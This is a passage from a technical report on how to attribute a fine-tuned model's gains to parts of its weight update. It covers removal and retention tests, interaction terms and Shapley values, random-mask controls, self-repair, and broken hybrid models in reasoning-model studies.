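The table gives the results for all five settings. Costs are in percentage points, and recovery is the share of the accuracy gain.

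| Setting | Base | Tuned | VO cost | QK cost | MLP cost | VO recovery | QK recovery | MLP recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 81% | 34% | 99% |
| Flowers102 | 78.7% | 99.0% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 55% | 20% | 86% |
| EuroSAT | 47.0% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 87% | 35% | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% | 74.3% | 6.1 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 43% | 19% | 68% |
| Flowers102 (ViT-B/16) | 69.7% | 97.4% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 44% | 13% | 81% |

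The results on Aircraft look quite different from those on Charts. Reverting the VO update lowers the score by 6.1 points, or 14% of the gain, and reverting the MLP update lowers it by 12.7 points, or 29%, so neither group is dispensable. Even so, keeping only one group's update recovers much more of the gain than removing that update loses, and this holds for all 15 combinations of group and setting. Keeping only the MLP update recovers the most in every setting, but the MLPs also have four times as many weights as VO.

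Liao and colleagues originally hypothesized that VO updates would be both unnecessary and insufficient. They expected that reverting these updates would lose at most 5 points and that keeping only them would recover at most 25% of the gain, while keeping only the MLP updates would recover at least half. The hypothesis failed because the VO updates alone recovered at least 43% in every setting. They then described the pattern as "operational redundancy", meaning that two groups of updates each recover a substantial share of the gain, but reverting either group loses at most 5 points. Charts, EuroSAT and the larger Flowers102 model meet this criterion, the last only barely. They extended the 5-point limit to all the groups after seeing earlier results, so the criterion is better treated as a description than as a confirmed prediction.

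All five models belong to one family and were trained with the same recipe, which allowed only the last six blocks to change. A recipe that trained every block, or only the VO weights, might distribute the gain differently. Only Charts has repeated training runs.

### Why the two tests disagree

Reversion and retention measure the effect of the same update in different surroundings. Divide the delta into two parts, A and B, and let v be the score of a model with the listed parts present. Here A is the VO update and B is everything else in the delta. The four possible models on Charts are:

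| Parts present | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (base model) | v(none) | 0.1359 |
| VO only | v(A) | 0.8218 |
| Everything except VO | v(B) | 0.9846 |
| Both (tuned model) | v(AB) | 0.9846 |

The removal cost of A is what A adds when B is already there, v(AB) − v(B). Its retention gain is what A adds to the base model, v(A) − v(none). Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

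I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

For Charts, the removal cost is 0.9846 − 0.9846 = 0 and the retention gain is 0.8218 − 0.1359 = 0.6859, so I = −0.6859. Swapping A and B doesn't change I, so everything except VO gives the same value, with a removal cost of 0.1628 and a retention gain of 0.8487.

If the interaction is zero, the two parts' gains add up and both tests give the same result. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) calls this arrangement an ADDER gate, alongside the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. If the interaction is positive, the parts need each other, and the removal test gives the larger number. If it is negative, the parts together achieve less than the sum of their separate gains.

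Interference, as well as redundancy, can cause a negative interaction. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies an averaged version of the formula to the inputs of robot-control models, interprets a negative value as either redundancy or suppression, where one part interferes with the other. Two updates that each help alone but interfere with each other when combined would also give a negative value. On Charts, the tuned model does as well as the better of the two hybrids, so harmful interference is an unlikely explanation.

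The calculation has a small flaw, because the output projection's bias stays tuned in both edits and so counts as part of both A and B. Using the VO-only model with all biases at base values would change the interaction only from −0.686 to −0.683.

### Dividing the credit between two groups

A single number for each group's contribution has to take both surroundings into account. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by adding the players one at a time, recording how much each adds on arrival, and averaging over every possible order. With two groups there are only two orders. VO adds 0.6859 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

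φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)] = ½(0.6859 + 0) ≈ 0.343.

Each part's Shapley value is the mean of its retention gain and its removal cost. For the rest of the delta, the mean of 0.8487 and 0.1628 is 0.506. The two Shapley values add up to the full gain of 0.849, whereas the removal costs add up to 0.163 and the retention gains to 1.535. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) presents removing one item, including one item and the Shapley value as different ways of summarising the same set of removals.

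Each of the two lamps has a removal cost of 0 and a retention gain of 1, while each of the two keys has a removal cost of 1 and a retention gain of 0. Averaging the two measures gives every lamp and every key the same Shapley value, one half. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish redundancy, as with the lamps, from mutual dependence, as with the keys, so a report should also give the removal cost and the retention gain.

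Shapley values also depend on how the experimenter divides the delta. Splitting it into VO, QK and MLP updates gives eight possible models. Liao and colleagues built all eight, if we ignore the layer normalization updates, which recovered none of the accuracy gain on their own. On Charts, their results give Shapley values of about 0.32 for VO, 0.13 for QK and 0.40 for the MLPs. VO's share of the gain falls from 40% to 38% only because the rest of the delta counts as two groups instead of one.

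With n groups, an exact calculation requires 2ⁿ models. Treating the three kinds of update separately in each of the six blocks would make 18 groups and 262,144 models. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) makes the calculation feasible for individual neurons by estimating the values from adaptively chosen samples. That paper sets the removed neurons to zero, but dividing up the gain from fine-tuning requires returning each removed group to its base weights.

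### What loss and margins reveal

Accuracy can't rise above 100%, which explains most of the interaction on Charts. If the gains from VO and from the rest of the delta were additive, the tuned model would score 167%. Any two parts that each bring a model close to a perfect score must therefore have a negative interaction, however they work inside the network.

Suppose the base model's margin on an image is −2, so it gives the wrong answer, and two updates each add 3. The margin is 1 with either update alone and 4 with both, so the model is right in all three cases. Reverting one of the two updates doesn't change accuracy, so they are redundant for getting the answer right, and their interaction in accuracy is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. They aren't redundant for the margin, where their effects add exactly and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + (−2) = 0.

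Liao and colleagues' results fit this picture quite well. The table shows the effects of VO on loss and margin.

| Setting | Loss cost | Loss recovery | Margin cost | Margin recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | −0.008 | 75% | 1.52 | 28% |
| Flowers102 | 0.040 | 63% | 1.46 | 26% |
| EuroSAT | 0.004 | 82% | 2.94 | 23% |
| Aircraft | 0.202 | 51% | 0.98 | 27% |
| Flowers102 (ViT-B/16) | 0.115 | 49% | 1.36 | 24% |

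On Charts and EuroSAT, reverting VO had no clear effect on the loss, since both intervals include zero. Yet retaining VO alone recovered most of the improvement in loss, so the contrast doesn't arise only from measuring accuracy. But loss, like accuracy, levels off, because it is already near zero for a confident correct answer and more confidence can barely reduce it. Margins have no such limit, and they fell in all five settings when VO was reverted.

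The results of the two tests are also much closer when measured by margin than by accuracy. On Charts, the tuned model's mean margin was 7.58. The base model got 86% of the images wrong, so its mean margin was probably negative. If it was zero or lower, tuning raised the margin by at least 7.58, and reverting VO removed at most 20% of that gain. Retaining VO recovered 28%. In accuracy, reverting VO removed 0% of the gain and retaining it recovered 81%. Much of the redundancy on Charts is therefore spare margin. The tuned model had more margin than it needed to get these images right, and reverting VO removed only some of the excess.

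The update is still redundant in practice, because removing it leaves the answers unchanged. This may not hold for blurrier images or a larger set of classes, where the tuned model would have a smaller margin.

### Comparing the VO weights with random weights

VO recovers a large share of the gain, but perhaps any set of weights of that size would. Liao and colleagues test this with ten random masks, each with the same number of weights as VO. In this comparison, the VO model's biases are also at their base values.

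| Setting | Loss recovery, VO weights | Loss recovery, random masks (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 75% | 56% |
| Flowers102 | 63% | 34% |
| EuroSAT | 82% | 61% |
| Aircraft | 50% | 28% |
| Flowers102 (ViT-B/16) | 48% | 26% |

VO did better than all ten random masks in every setting. On Aircraft, where no model comes near 100%, its accuracy was 49.3%, against 40.4% for the best random mask. So it matters which weights the mask contains. But a random sixth of the delta still recovered more than half of the loss improvement on Charts, so the useful changes must be spread widely across the weights.

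Loss recovery differed by at most 0.3 percentage points across the ten masks within a setting. In ViT-L/14, each mask keeps about 2.1 million entries per layer, so random differences between masks average out. We would learn little from adding more masks. It would be more useful to retrain the model with different seeds, or to control for something the masks don't hold fixed.

The most important of these is the norm of the retained delta (the square root of its summed squared entries), for the reason given in the earlier discussion of masks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control for a pruning experiment. Its random set has the same number of weights as the targeted set in every matrix and in each of ten magnitude ranges. A removal test could do the same but sort the delta's entries by size instead of the weights. A mask that covers whole matrices, such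 as VO, leaves no untargeted entries in them, so the experimenter would have to draw the random set from other matrices in the same layer and match only the sizes.

A random control can also go wrong by drawing from the wrong pool, which can hide that a plausible rule for choosing weights does worse than chance. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines masks that determine which LoRA weights to train. LoRA starts with B at zero, which makes the initial gradient for A zero too, so a mask that selects the weights with the largest gradients at that point contains only entries of B. An ordinary random mask draws from both matrices. When both masks were restricted to the same number of entries from B, the random mask led to less forgetting in all seven training runs. Loss on earlier tasks rose by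 an average of 0.29 with the random mask and 0.45 with the gradient mask. The difference in accuracy was inconclusive.

Training a random subset of weights is different from keeping a random subset of a finished delta. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), reinforcement learning on a random 1% to 0.05% of a language model's weights gave results close to those of training all of them. The selected weights could adapt during training to the others staying fixed. Updates kept from a finished delta could not adapt to the removal of the rest, so they may recover much less of the gain.

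### Whether the retained models fix the same errors

If two updates each recover 60% of a gain, they may be correcting the same images or largely different ones. Liao and colleagues took the images the base model got wrong and counted how many both the VO-only and MLP-only models got right. The share was 79% on Charts, 52% on Flowers102, 81% on EuroSAT, 25% on Aircraft and 40% on the smaller Flowers102 model.

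Some overlap would occur by chance, so they compared these shares with the product of the two models' separate correction rates. The shares exceeded that product by 1.8 points on Charts and 11.4 on Aircraft. On Charts, MLP retention fixed about 97% of the base model's errors, so almost anything that VO fixed was bound to be among them, and the small excess does not make the overlap unimportant. The two models could have differed more on Aircraft, but they still tended to fix the same images.

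Some images are easier than others, however, and any two improved models would probably get those right first. Shared corrections therefore show that the updates can replace each other on particular images, but not that they use the same internal computation. Counting every agreement would also overstate the shared corrections, because the models can agree on a wrong answer. On Aircraft, the two retained models agreed on 793 of the 1,379 images the base model got wrong, but 448 of those agreements were on the same wrong answer.

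### Removing directions that match the task

Liao and colleagues also tried to identify what the VO updates had learned. For each attention head, they factorised the change in the product of its value and output matrices and took the two strongest directions that this change writes to the residual stream. They approximated each direction as a combination of ten text vectors from a dictionary of more than a thousand general words and phrases, plus a set of task-specific ones. They counted a direction as task-related if the ten included a phrase from the task and the match was closer than for 99.9% of random directions.

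On Charts, 41 of the 96 heads had such a direction. When they trained on the same images with generic descriptions instead of financial ones, none did. So the method detects something the training text put into the weights. But the model may not depend on it, since reverting VO in all 96 heads of the first model didn't reduce its performance.

To test the directions themselves, they started from a VO-only model and projected the task-related directions out of the output matrices. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the same heads. Removing the task-related directions reduced recovery more in every setting. The difference was 37 percentage points on Charts, 74 on EuroSAT and between 8 and 18 in the other three. Only EuroSAT met their criterion for a majority contribution, which required recovery to fall by at least half.

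As explained in the earlier discussion of masks, a projection also deletes pretrained content, and in the chart model most of what it deleted was pretrained. In the fully tuned chart model, projecting out 56 task-related directions lowered the score by 2.9 points, while reverting the entire VO update did not lower it. Losing part of what fine-tuning added to VO is unlikely to hurt more than losing all of it, so the damage probably came from losing pretrained content.

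The random directions may also have been too gentle a control. In these models, a head can write to only 64 of the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions (768 in the smaller model). A direction drawn at random from the whole stream would mostly miss what the head writes, and removing it would barely change the matrix. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) shows how to correct for this. Removing a fraction α of direction u from a matrix W changes it by αuuᵀW, which has norm α‖uᵀW‖. For a random direction r, the experimenter can match that norm by setting the fraction to

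α_r = α‖uᵀW‖ / ‖rᵀW‖.

If r hardly overlaps with W, this fraction can exceed 1, and the edit reverses the direction instead of removing it. In that case it would be better to draw the random directions from the subspace the head can write to.

### Self-repair after removal

Removing an update may also do little harm because later layers compensate for the change. Researchers first noticed this in ablation experiments, which delete or replace a component's whole output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this self-repair for individual heads by comparing the change in the correct token's score with the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to that score without help from later layers. If a head adds 0.5 directly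 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up 0.3.

Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the ablated head's original effect. Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalization alone. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream's vector, and the final normalization then scales up everything that remains, including the other evidence for the correct token.

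In a well-known example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the name copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is a negative interaction in the earlier formula.

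Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranking the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. This ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main heads are removed. The same approach would work for deltas. After reverting VO, an experimenter could revert each remaining group in turn and see which reversions lower the score more than they did before. On Charts, reverting the MLP update lowers the score by 1.4 points while the VO update is in place. With VO already reverted, it lowers the score by 56 points, because only the QK updates remain and the model scores about 42% with those alone.

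Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts are active all along and push against the main signal, so removing the signal removes what they were opposing. They tested this in four language models that judged statements as true or false, gradually turning down the signal of one or two key neurons instead of deleting it. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, for 68 of the 81 parts they could test, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. They attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the tasks and measurements differ.

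There is independent evidence that layers oppose one another in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, more strongly when the previous layer writes more. If fine-tuning strengthens one layer's output and a later layer cancels some of the increase, reverting the earlier layer also removes the cancellation. The score then falls by less than the size of the update would suggest.

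A model can appear to repair itself even when no component reacts to the removal of another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this with a model in which, on a given input, each component adds a fixed amount to a decision score, independent of the others. On one input the score is −1 and each component contributes −0.5. On a second input, which calls for the opposite decision, each contributes 1. Copying one component's value from the second input to the first raises the score by 1.5 and flips the decision, while deleting a component raises it by only 0.5 and does not. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the decision but none is necessary, even though the remaining components never compensate for a deletion. The example with margins above works in much the same way.

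The CLIP results could therefore come from spare margin, from adjustment by later layers, or from both. Liao and colleagues left all the later computation running after each edit, so their scores include any adjustment. A further experiment could look for it by reverting VO in a single block and holding the outputs of all later blocks at their tuned-model values, much as Gong and colleagues froze their backup heads. If accuracy then fell further than under the ordinary reversion, the later blocks must have been compensating. If it did not fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because the frozen outputs would still contain whatever those blocks had computed from the tuned VO weights.

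## When removal breaks the model instead of removing a capability

Removing part of a fine-tuning update can break the model, which makes that part look more important than it is. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights together, so a model that mixes base and tuned weights can fail simply because the two are incompatible. The score then falls by more than the removed part contributed. In a retention test, which keeps only one part of the update, the same mismatch can make that part look less important than it is. The part may hold much of the new ability and still score nothing because it doesn't work with the base weights around it.

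### How tuned weights come to depend on each other

Suppose a normalization layer multiplies a number by 1 and the next matrix multiplies it by 0.6. Fine-tuning changes the first multiplier to 2 and the second to 0.3. The product is still 0.6, so fine-tuning has contributed nothing here. Reverting only the matrix weight makes the product 1.2, and reverting only the normalization makes it 0.3. Either edit could ruin the computation that follows, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the reverted change had contributed something. Real deltas rarely cancel this exactly, but weights that changed together can cause a milder form of the same error.

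According to *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025), even small discrepancies in early layers grow as they pass through the network. The paper also hypothesizes that models further from their base suffer more.

The clearest evidence of mismatch comes from models in which neither part lacked the knowledge. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of factual information each stored per weight. The weights in the transformer blocks could take only three values. They took a model that stored 0.338 bits per weight and trained several copies of it further, each at a different learning rate. They then combined the transformer blocks of the original with the embedding and output head of a copy, and vice versa.

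| Learning rate of the copy | Bits stored by the copy | Bits stored by the two hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.348 | 0.281 and 0.303 |
| 0.0004 | 0.353 | 0.286 and 0.297 |
| 0.0003 | 0.305 | 0.019 and 0.014 |

The third copy had kept 90% of the original's capacity, but its hybrids kept only about 5%. An experimenter who saw only the hybrids might conclude that whichever part was swapped held nearly all the knowledge. The models were tiny and had unusually coarse weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary language models.

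Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, found a related effect in three speech recognition models that they fine-tuned on Chinese dialects. After each of the first ten training updates, they joined the first layers of the base model to the remaining layers of the tuned model, and the reverse, at every possible boundary. The joined parts generally matched worst around the point where the tuned model was making the most errors, and matched better by the tenth update. Higher learning rates made the mismatch worse, whereas in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's table the lowest of the three rates caused the damage. So neither the learning rate nor the amount of training reliably predicts whether a hybrid will work.

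Many hybrids still work. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) moved groups of layers from vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning into their supervised predecessors, and the hybrids reasoned better than those predecessors.

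### Moving one module at a time from a reasoning model

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, used hybrids to look for the weights responsible for mathematical reasoning. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and their tuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version of that base fine-tuned on long worked solutions. In what this report calls a retention test, they moved one type of module at a time from the tuned model into the base, without further training, and tested the hybrids on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024.

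| Model | Score | Problems solved | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Base with tuned output projection | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Base with tuned query, key and value | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Base with tuned MLP | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Reasoning model | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

The output projection recovered 80% of the gain, but that is only four problems out of five, too few to be decisive. One problem more or less would have moved recovery to 100% or 60%.

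The evidence is weak even on the most favourable assumption, that the hybrid solved both problems the base model solved and four others. If the edit had no real effect, each problem that only one model solved would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a 7B model's AIME score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 problems when only the hardware changed. Shao and Wu give no error bars and rely instead on agreement between several kinds of experiment.

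The zeros are even weaker evidence, since the base solved only two problems. For the query, key and value hybrid, a drop from two to zero could easily be chance. The MLP hybrid was clearly broken, but the evidence for that is its text rather than its score. It wrote more than the reasoning model did, and its sample answer to a problem about a morning walk repeated phrases about walking speeds. Because the model was broken, we can't tell from its score of zero whether the MLP delta contains anything useful for mathematics.

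The prompt could also make a hybrid look more broken than it was. Merged models often gave nonsensical answers through the software's chat interface but coherent ones through its plain text-generation interface. Shao and Wu suspected that the models were processing the system prompt incorrectly, and used the plain interface.

### Why the result did not carry over to 7B

At 7B, moving the output projection no longer notably improved performance on hard mathematics. It did not lower performance either, and it still made the answers longer, so longer answers alone were not enough to solve more problems. Moving the other attention projections or the MLP still lowered performance considerably.

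Shao and Wu attribute the failure to layer normalization, whose weights differed much more between the base and reasoning models at this size. This is reasonable, but the hybrid still failed to reason effectively when they moved the normalization weights along with the output projection. They suggest that the remaining base weights were incompatible with the tuned normalization. That may be true, but it is hard to test if one can propose another mismatch after each failed repair. The result would fit equally well if the output projection supplies little of the reasoning gain at 7B.

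They then switched from assembling hybrids to fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 1,000 worked solutions, with most of the weights frozen. In every run, they also trained the normalization weights, the embeddings and the output head, because training failed to converge without the last two. The table gives AIME results as the number of problems solved. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

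| Trained weights | 32B: AIME | 32B: MATH500 | 32B: GPQA | 14B: AIME | 14B: MATH500 | 14B: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 83.6% | 48.5% | 4 | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| Embeddings and head | 6 | 75.6% | 44.4% | 4 | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| The same plus output projection | 11 | 89.0% | 52.0% | 8 | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| The same plus all attention projections | 9 | 88.6% | 52.5% | 7 | 85.4% | 49.0% |
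| All weights | 11 | 90.6% | 59.1% | 8 | 87.2% | 53.0% |

Training the output projection clearly helped, adding 13.4 points on MATH500 at 32B and 12.6 at 14B compared with training only the embeddings, head and normalization. It matched full fine-tuning on AIME but fell short on the larger benchmarks, where it achieved 77% and 61% of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH500 and only 33% and 44% on GPQA.

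The missing comparison is a run that trains the MLP, or an equal number of randomly chosen weights, instead of the output projection. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on commonsense questions in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, though without the output projection. Training only two MLP projections did nearly as well as training the query, key and value projections too, while training only the query, key and value projections did much worse. Shao and Wu's reasoning about the output projection would imply that the skill of answering commonsense questions belongs to the MLP.

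As with training a random subset of weights, training with frozen modules shows where a model *can* learn a skill, but not where a finished fine-tuning run put it. The trainable weights also adapt to one another, sometimes in ways that hurt performance. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), tuning only the attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B raised its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K by 10.2 points, and tuning only the MLPs raised it by 8.6. Tuning both lowered it by 14.8. Tuning the recurrent layers as well prevented this interference, even though tuning them alone was harmful.

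### The case for the output projection, and a rival account

Shao and Wu conclude that the output projection is "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning. The best argument for this is that quite different measurements support it. In the 14B and 32B models, the output projection's delta had at least twice the norm of any other module's, although each MLP matrix has about five times as many weights at 32B. Moving the projection into the 1.5B base without further training appeared to improve the model, although most edits would be expected to damage it. Training the output projection produced much of the gain at two larger sizes. One possible mechanism is that changing what attention heads write to the residual stream might make better use of steps that a mathematics-trained base can already carry out.

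A competing explanation is that the output projection is the part of the delta that works best without the rest. The MLP delta may hold as much of the reasoning gain but depend on inputs that only the tuned attention and normalization provide. Judging by the trainable weight counts in the 32B experiments, the MLPs are also about 16 times as large as the output projections, which gives a hybrid many more ways to fail. MLP deltas do not always fail on their own. In Liao and colleagues' CLIP models, they recovered more of the gain than any other group, although that fine-tuning had changed only six blocks.

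The rival account seems more plausible for the MLP merge's score of zero, and it is still unclear where most of the reasoning gain comes from. All of Shao and Wu's merges start from the base model, so they test whether a module's changes are sufficient for the gain. The obvious next experiment is to start from the reasoning model and revert only the output projection. If the score stayed close to seven problems, the projection could not be the single module that reasoning depends on. If it fell to two, that would support the hypothesis, unless reverting the projection had simply broken the model.

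### What a collapse can show about location

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also used a model's collapse to infer where reasoning is stored. They ranked a reasoning model's weights by gradient, the rate at which the loss on reasoning examples changes as a weight changes. They then inserted the updates for the 10%, 5% or 1% of weights with the highest or lowest gradients into the base model. Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 83.2% on GSM8K with the low-gradient updates, compared with 87.2% for the reasoning model, but collapsed completely with the high-gradient updates. They concluded that reasoning is stored mainly in weights with low gradients.

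A simpler explanation is that the loss is more sensitive to weights with high gradients, so even a small change to them has a large effect. Applying high-gradient updates without the changes that normally accompany them is therefore likely to do more damage than applying low-gradient ones, whether or not the updates contribute to reasoning. Low-gradient updates may leave the base model's existing ability largely intact. Yang and colleagues' tables include three related 7B models without the reasoning training, all of which score about 69% on GSM8K, so much of the 83.2% may reflect ability the model had before that training.

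The 7B delta may also have been computed from the wrong base. Yang and colleagues subtracted Qwen2.5-7B from the reasoning model, but Shao and Wu give its base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If so, the delta also contains the extra mathematics training that separates the two bases. This might help explain why two standard merging methods scored below 1% on GSM8K at 7B but 80% and 65% at 14B, where the two papers name the same base. The mismatch can't explain everything, because the high-gradient updates did worse at 14B and in a Llama model too.

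A second experiment by Shao and Wu shows why a model's collapse after a removal is poor evidence of where a capability is located. They set one type of matrix at a time to zero in blocks 5 to 30 of the 64-block Qwen2.5-32B and read the model's answers. The model produced nonsense when they zeroed the query or key projection, but still conversed sensibly when they zeroed the output projection. They inferred that the query and key projections matter for conversation and the output projection doesn't.

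However, an attention block can affect the rest of the network only through its output projection, so zeroing that projection removes the block's entire effect, including that of its queries and keys. If the model can still converse with these projections zeroed, it doesn't need the queries and keys in those blocks. Zeroing only the queries leaves the block running with attention that no longer depends on the current token, so it adds badly mixed information to the residual stream. The nonsense must come from that faulty output, since removing the output entirely does less harm.

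A working hybrid is therefore much more informative than a broken one. If inserting a part reliably lets a model solve new problems, that part is enough to add the ability to that base model. A collapse shows only that this combination of weights doesn't work. To learn more from the gradient experiment, one could insert random updates of equal total size, or revert the low-gradient updates in the reasoning model. If reasoning depends on those updates, reverting them should remove it but leave the text fluent.

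### Telling damage from loss

In an ordinary removal test, a reverted score below the base score is a warning sign of damage. Suppose the base model scores 40%, the tuned model 70% and the reverted model 25%. Removal lowered the score by 45 points, but fine-tuning had added only 30, so at least 15 points of the drop must be damage to something the base could already do. A reverted score between 40% and 70% is ambiguous because the drop may combine damage with the loss of what fine-tuning added.

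In ambiguous cases, it helps to test the hybrid on unrelated benchmarks, ideally ones where the base and tuned models score about equally. If the hybrid does much worse than both, the edit has damaged the model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) includes a version of this check for copying attention patterns between checkpoints. The model still correctly answered questions without the biasing cue after every swap of the layers of interest. Copying a checkpoint's own patterns back into it also reproduced its output scores to four decimal places, which ruled out a fault in the copying.

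A model can score normally on short questions even if its long reasoning is damaged, because small errors accumulate. If a solution takes 500 steps and every step must succeed, lowering the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.7% cuts the chance of a correct solution from 61% to 22%. A benchmark can also miss damage if it doesn't penalise nonsense. On HarmBench, which counts harmful responses, Yang and colleagues found that collapsed models looked extremely safe, with attack success rates of 0% to 2%, because their incoherent output contained nothing for the classifier to flag.

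A quick way to check fluency is to read a sample of outputs and count repeated phrases and answers that hit the length limit. Average length alone is ambiguous because both careful reasoning and endless repetition increase it. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, is also unreliable. In Yang and colleagues' 7B experiments, two merged models had perplexities of 44 and 46, but the first scored 1.8% on GSM8K and the second 50.4%. A merged Llama model had a normal perplexity of 10.6 and scored 30.6% on competition mathematics but only 0.5% on GSM8K, which is much easier. That pattern looks more like a failure to present answers in the expected form than a loss of mathematical ability.

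Reverting random parts of the delta with the same total norm as the targeted edit tests whether any change that large would break the model. If the random edit does equal damage, the original drop in performance is weak evidence about the chosen weights. If it does less, the chosen weights matter more, but possibly because other weights depend on them rather than because they hold the skill. Random choices can also include important weights by accident. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, two random sets of layers in one model included an important layer and transferred 63% to 74% of the effect under study. Ten sets without any of the relevant layers transferred between −29% and 14%.

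Reverting a module together with the normalization that feeds it can fix a mismatch in scale. If the hybrid recovers, a mismatch caused at least part of the first drop. If it doesn't, as happened with Shao and Wu's 7B model, the cause may be a different mismatch or a real loss of capability. Reverting the normalization alone is a necessary control, because fine-tuning may have made useful changes to those weights too.

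Brief retraining is the most direct test of whether the remaining weights still hold the skill. The experimenter trains the hybrid and the base model in the same way, on general text that doesn't teach the skill. If the hybrid regains the skill and the base model doesn't acquire it, the tuned weights left in the hybrid probably still carried it. Training on examples of the skill would spoil the test, because the hybrid could relearn it from them.

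How quickly a model recovers also indicates how much of a capability survived. In Wang and colleagues' speech models, recognition broke down within the first few updates but, in the milder cases, was recovering by the tenth. Ten updates covered only 6,400 recordings, far too few to learn speech recognition from scratch, so most of the ability must have survived. Accuracy on Mandarin, which was not in the training data, often remained worse. When the researchers altered the early updates to avoid the breakdown, Mandarin accuracy still fell later, so the lasting loss did not depend on the breakdown.

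A failure to recover after retraining is harder to interpret. Paudel and Sheshappanavar retrained three models whose measured knowledge had collapsed, and none regained its former level in the time allowed. But when they scored collapsed models token by token, names, cities, and birth days and years were as predictable as before. The entire increase in loss came from the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict. The models still had nearly all the facts, even though their overall score had fallen by more than half.

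## Removing the delta gradually by scaling it or dropping random entries

Reverting a module removes all of one part of the delta. An experimenter can also scale down the whole delta evenly, or drop randomly chosen entries, and measure how the score changes as the edit gets larger. These tests show how much of the update an ability depends on, but not where the ability is located. Results from random dropping are easy to misread because the usual procedure scales up the remaining entries to make up for the dropped ones.

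### What the scaling coefficient does

In θ0 + λΔ, λ sets how much of the delta is added to the base weights, and varying it shows how the model's behavior depends on that amount. The table tracks one weight, which fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.53.

| λ | Weight | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.470 | Negation: as far from the base as the tuned model, in the opposite direction |
| 0 | 0.500 | Base model |
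| 0.5 | 0.515 | Interpolation: halfway between base and tuned |
| 1 | 0.530 | Tuned model |
| 1.5 | 0.545 | Extrapolation: further in the direction fine-tuning moved |

Scaling the delta moves the weights along the straight line between the base and fine-tuned models, but training usually follows a curved path, so an interpolated model is not an earlier checkpoint.

Half the delta rarely keeps exactly half the gain. Let G(λ) be the reduction in loss relative to the base model. A second-order expansion around the base weights gives

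G(λ) ≈ aλ − ½hλ²,

where a is the rate at which the loss first falls along the delta, and h = ΔᵀHΔ is the curvature in that direction (H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). If we measure everything in units of the full gain, so that G(1) = 1, then a = 1 + h/2 and

G(½) = ½ + h/8.

| Curvature h | G(λ) | Gain at λ = ½ | Best λ | Gain at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | λ² | 25% | No maximum | 100% |
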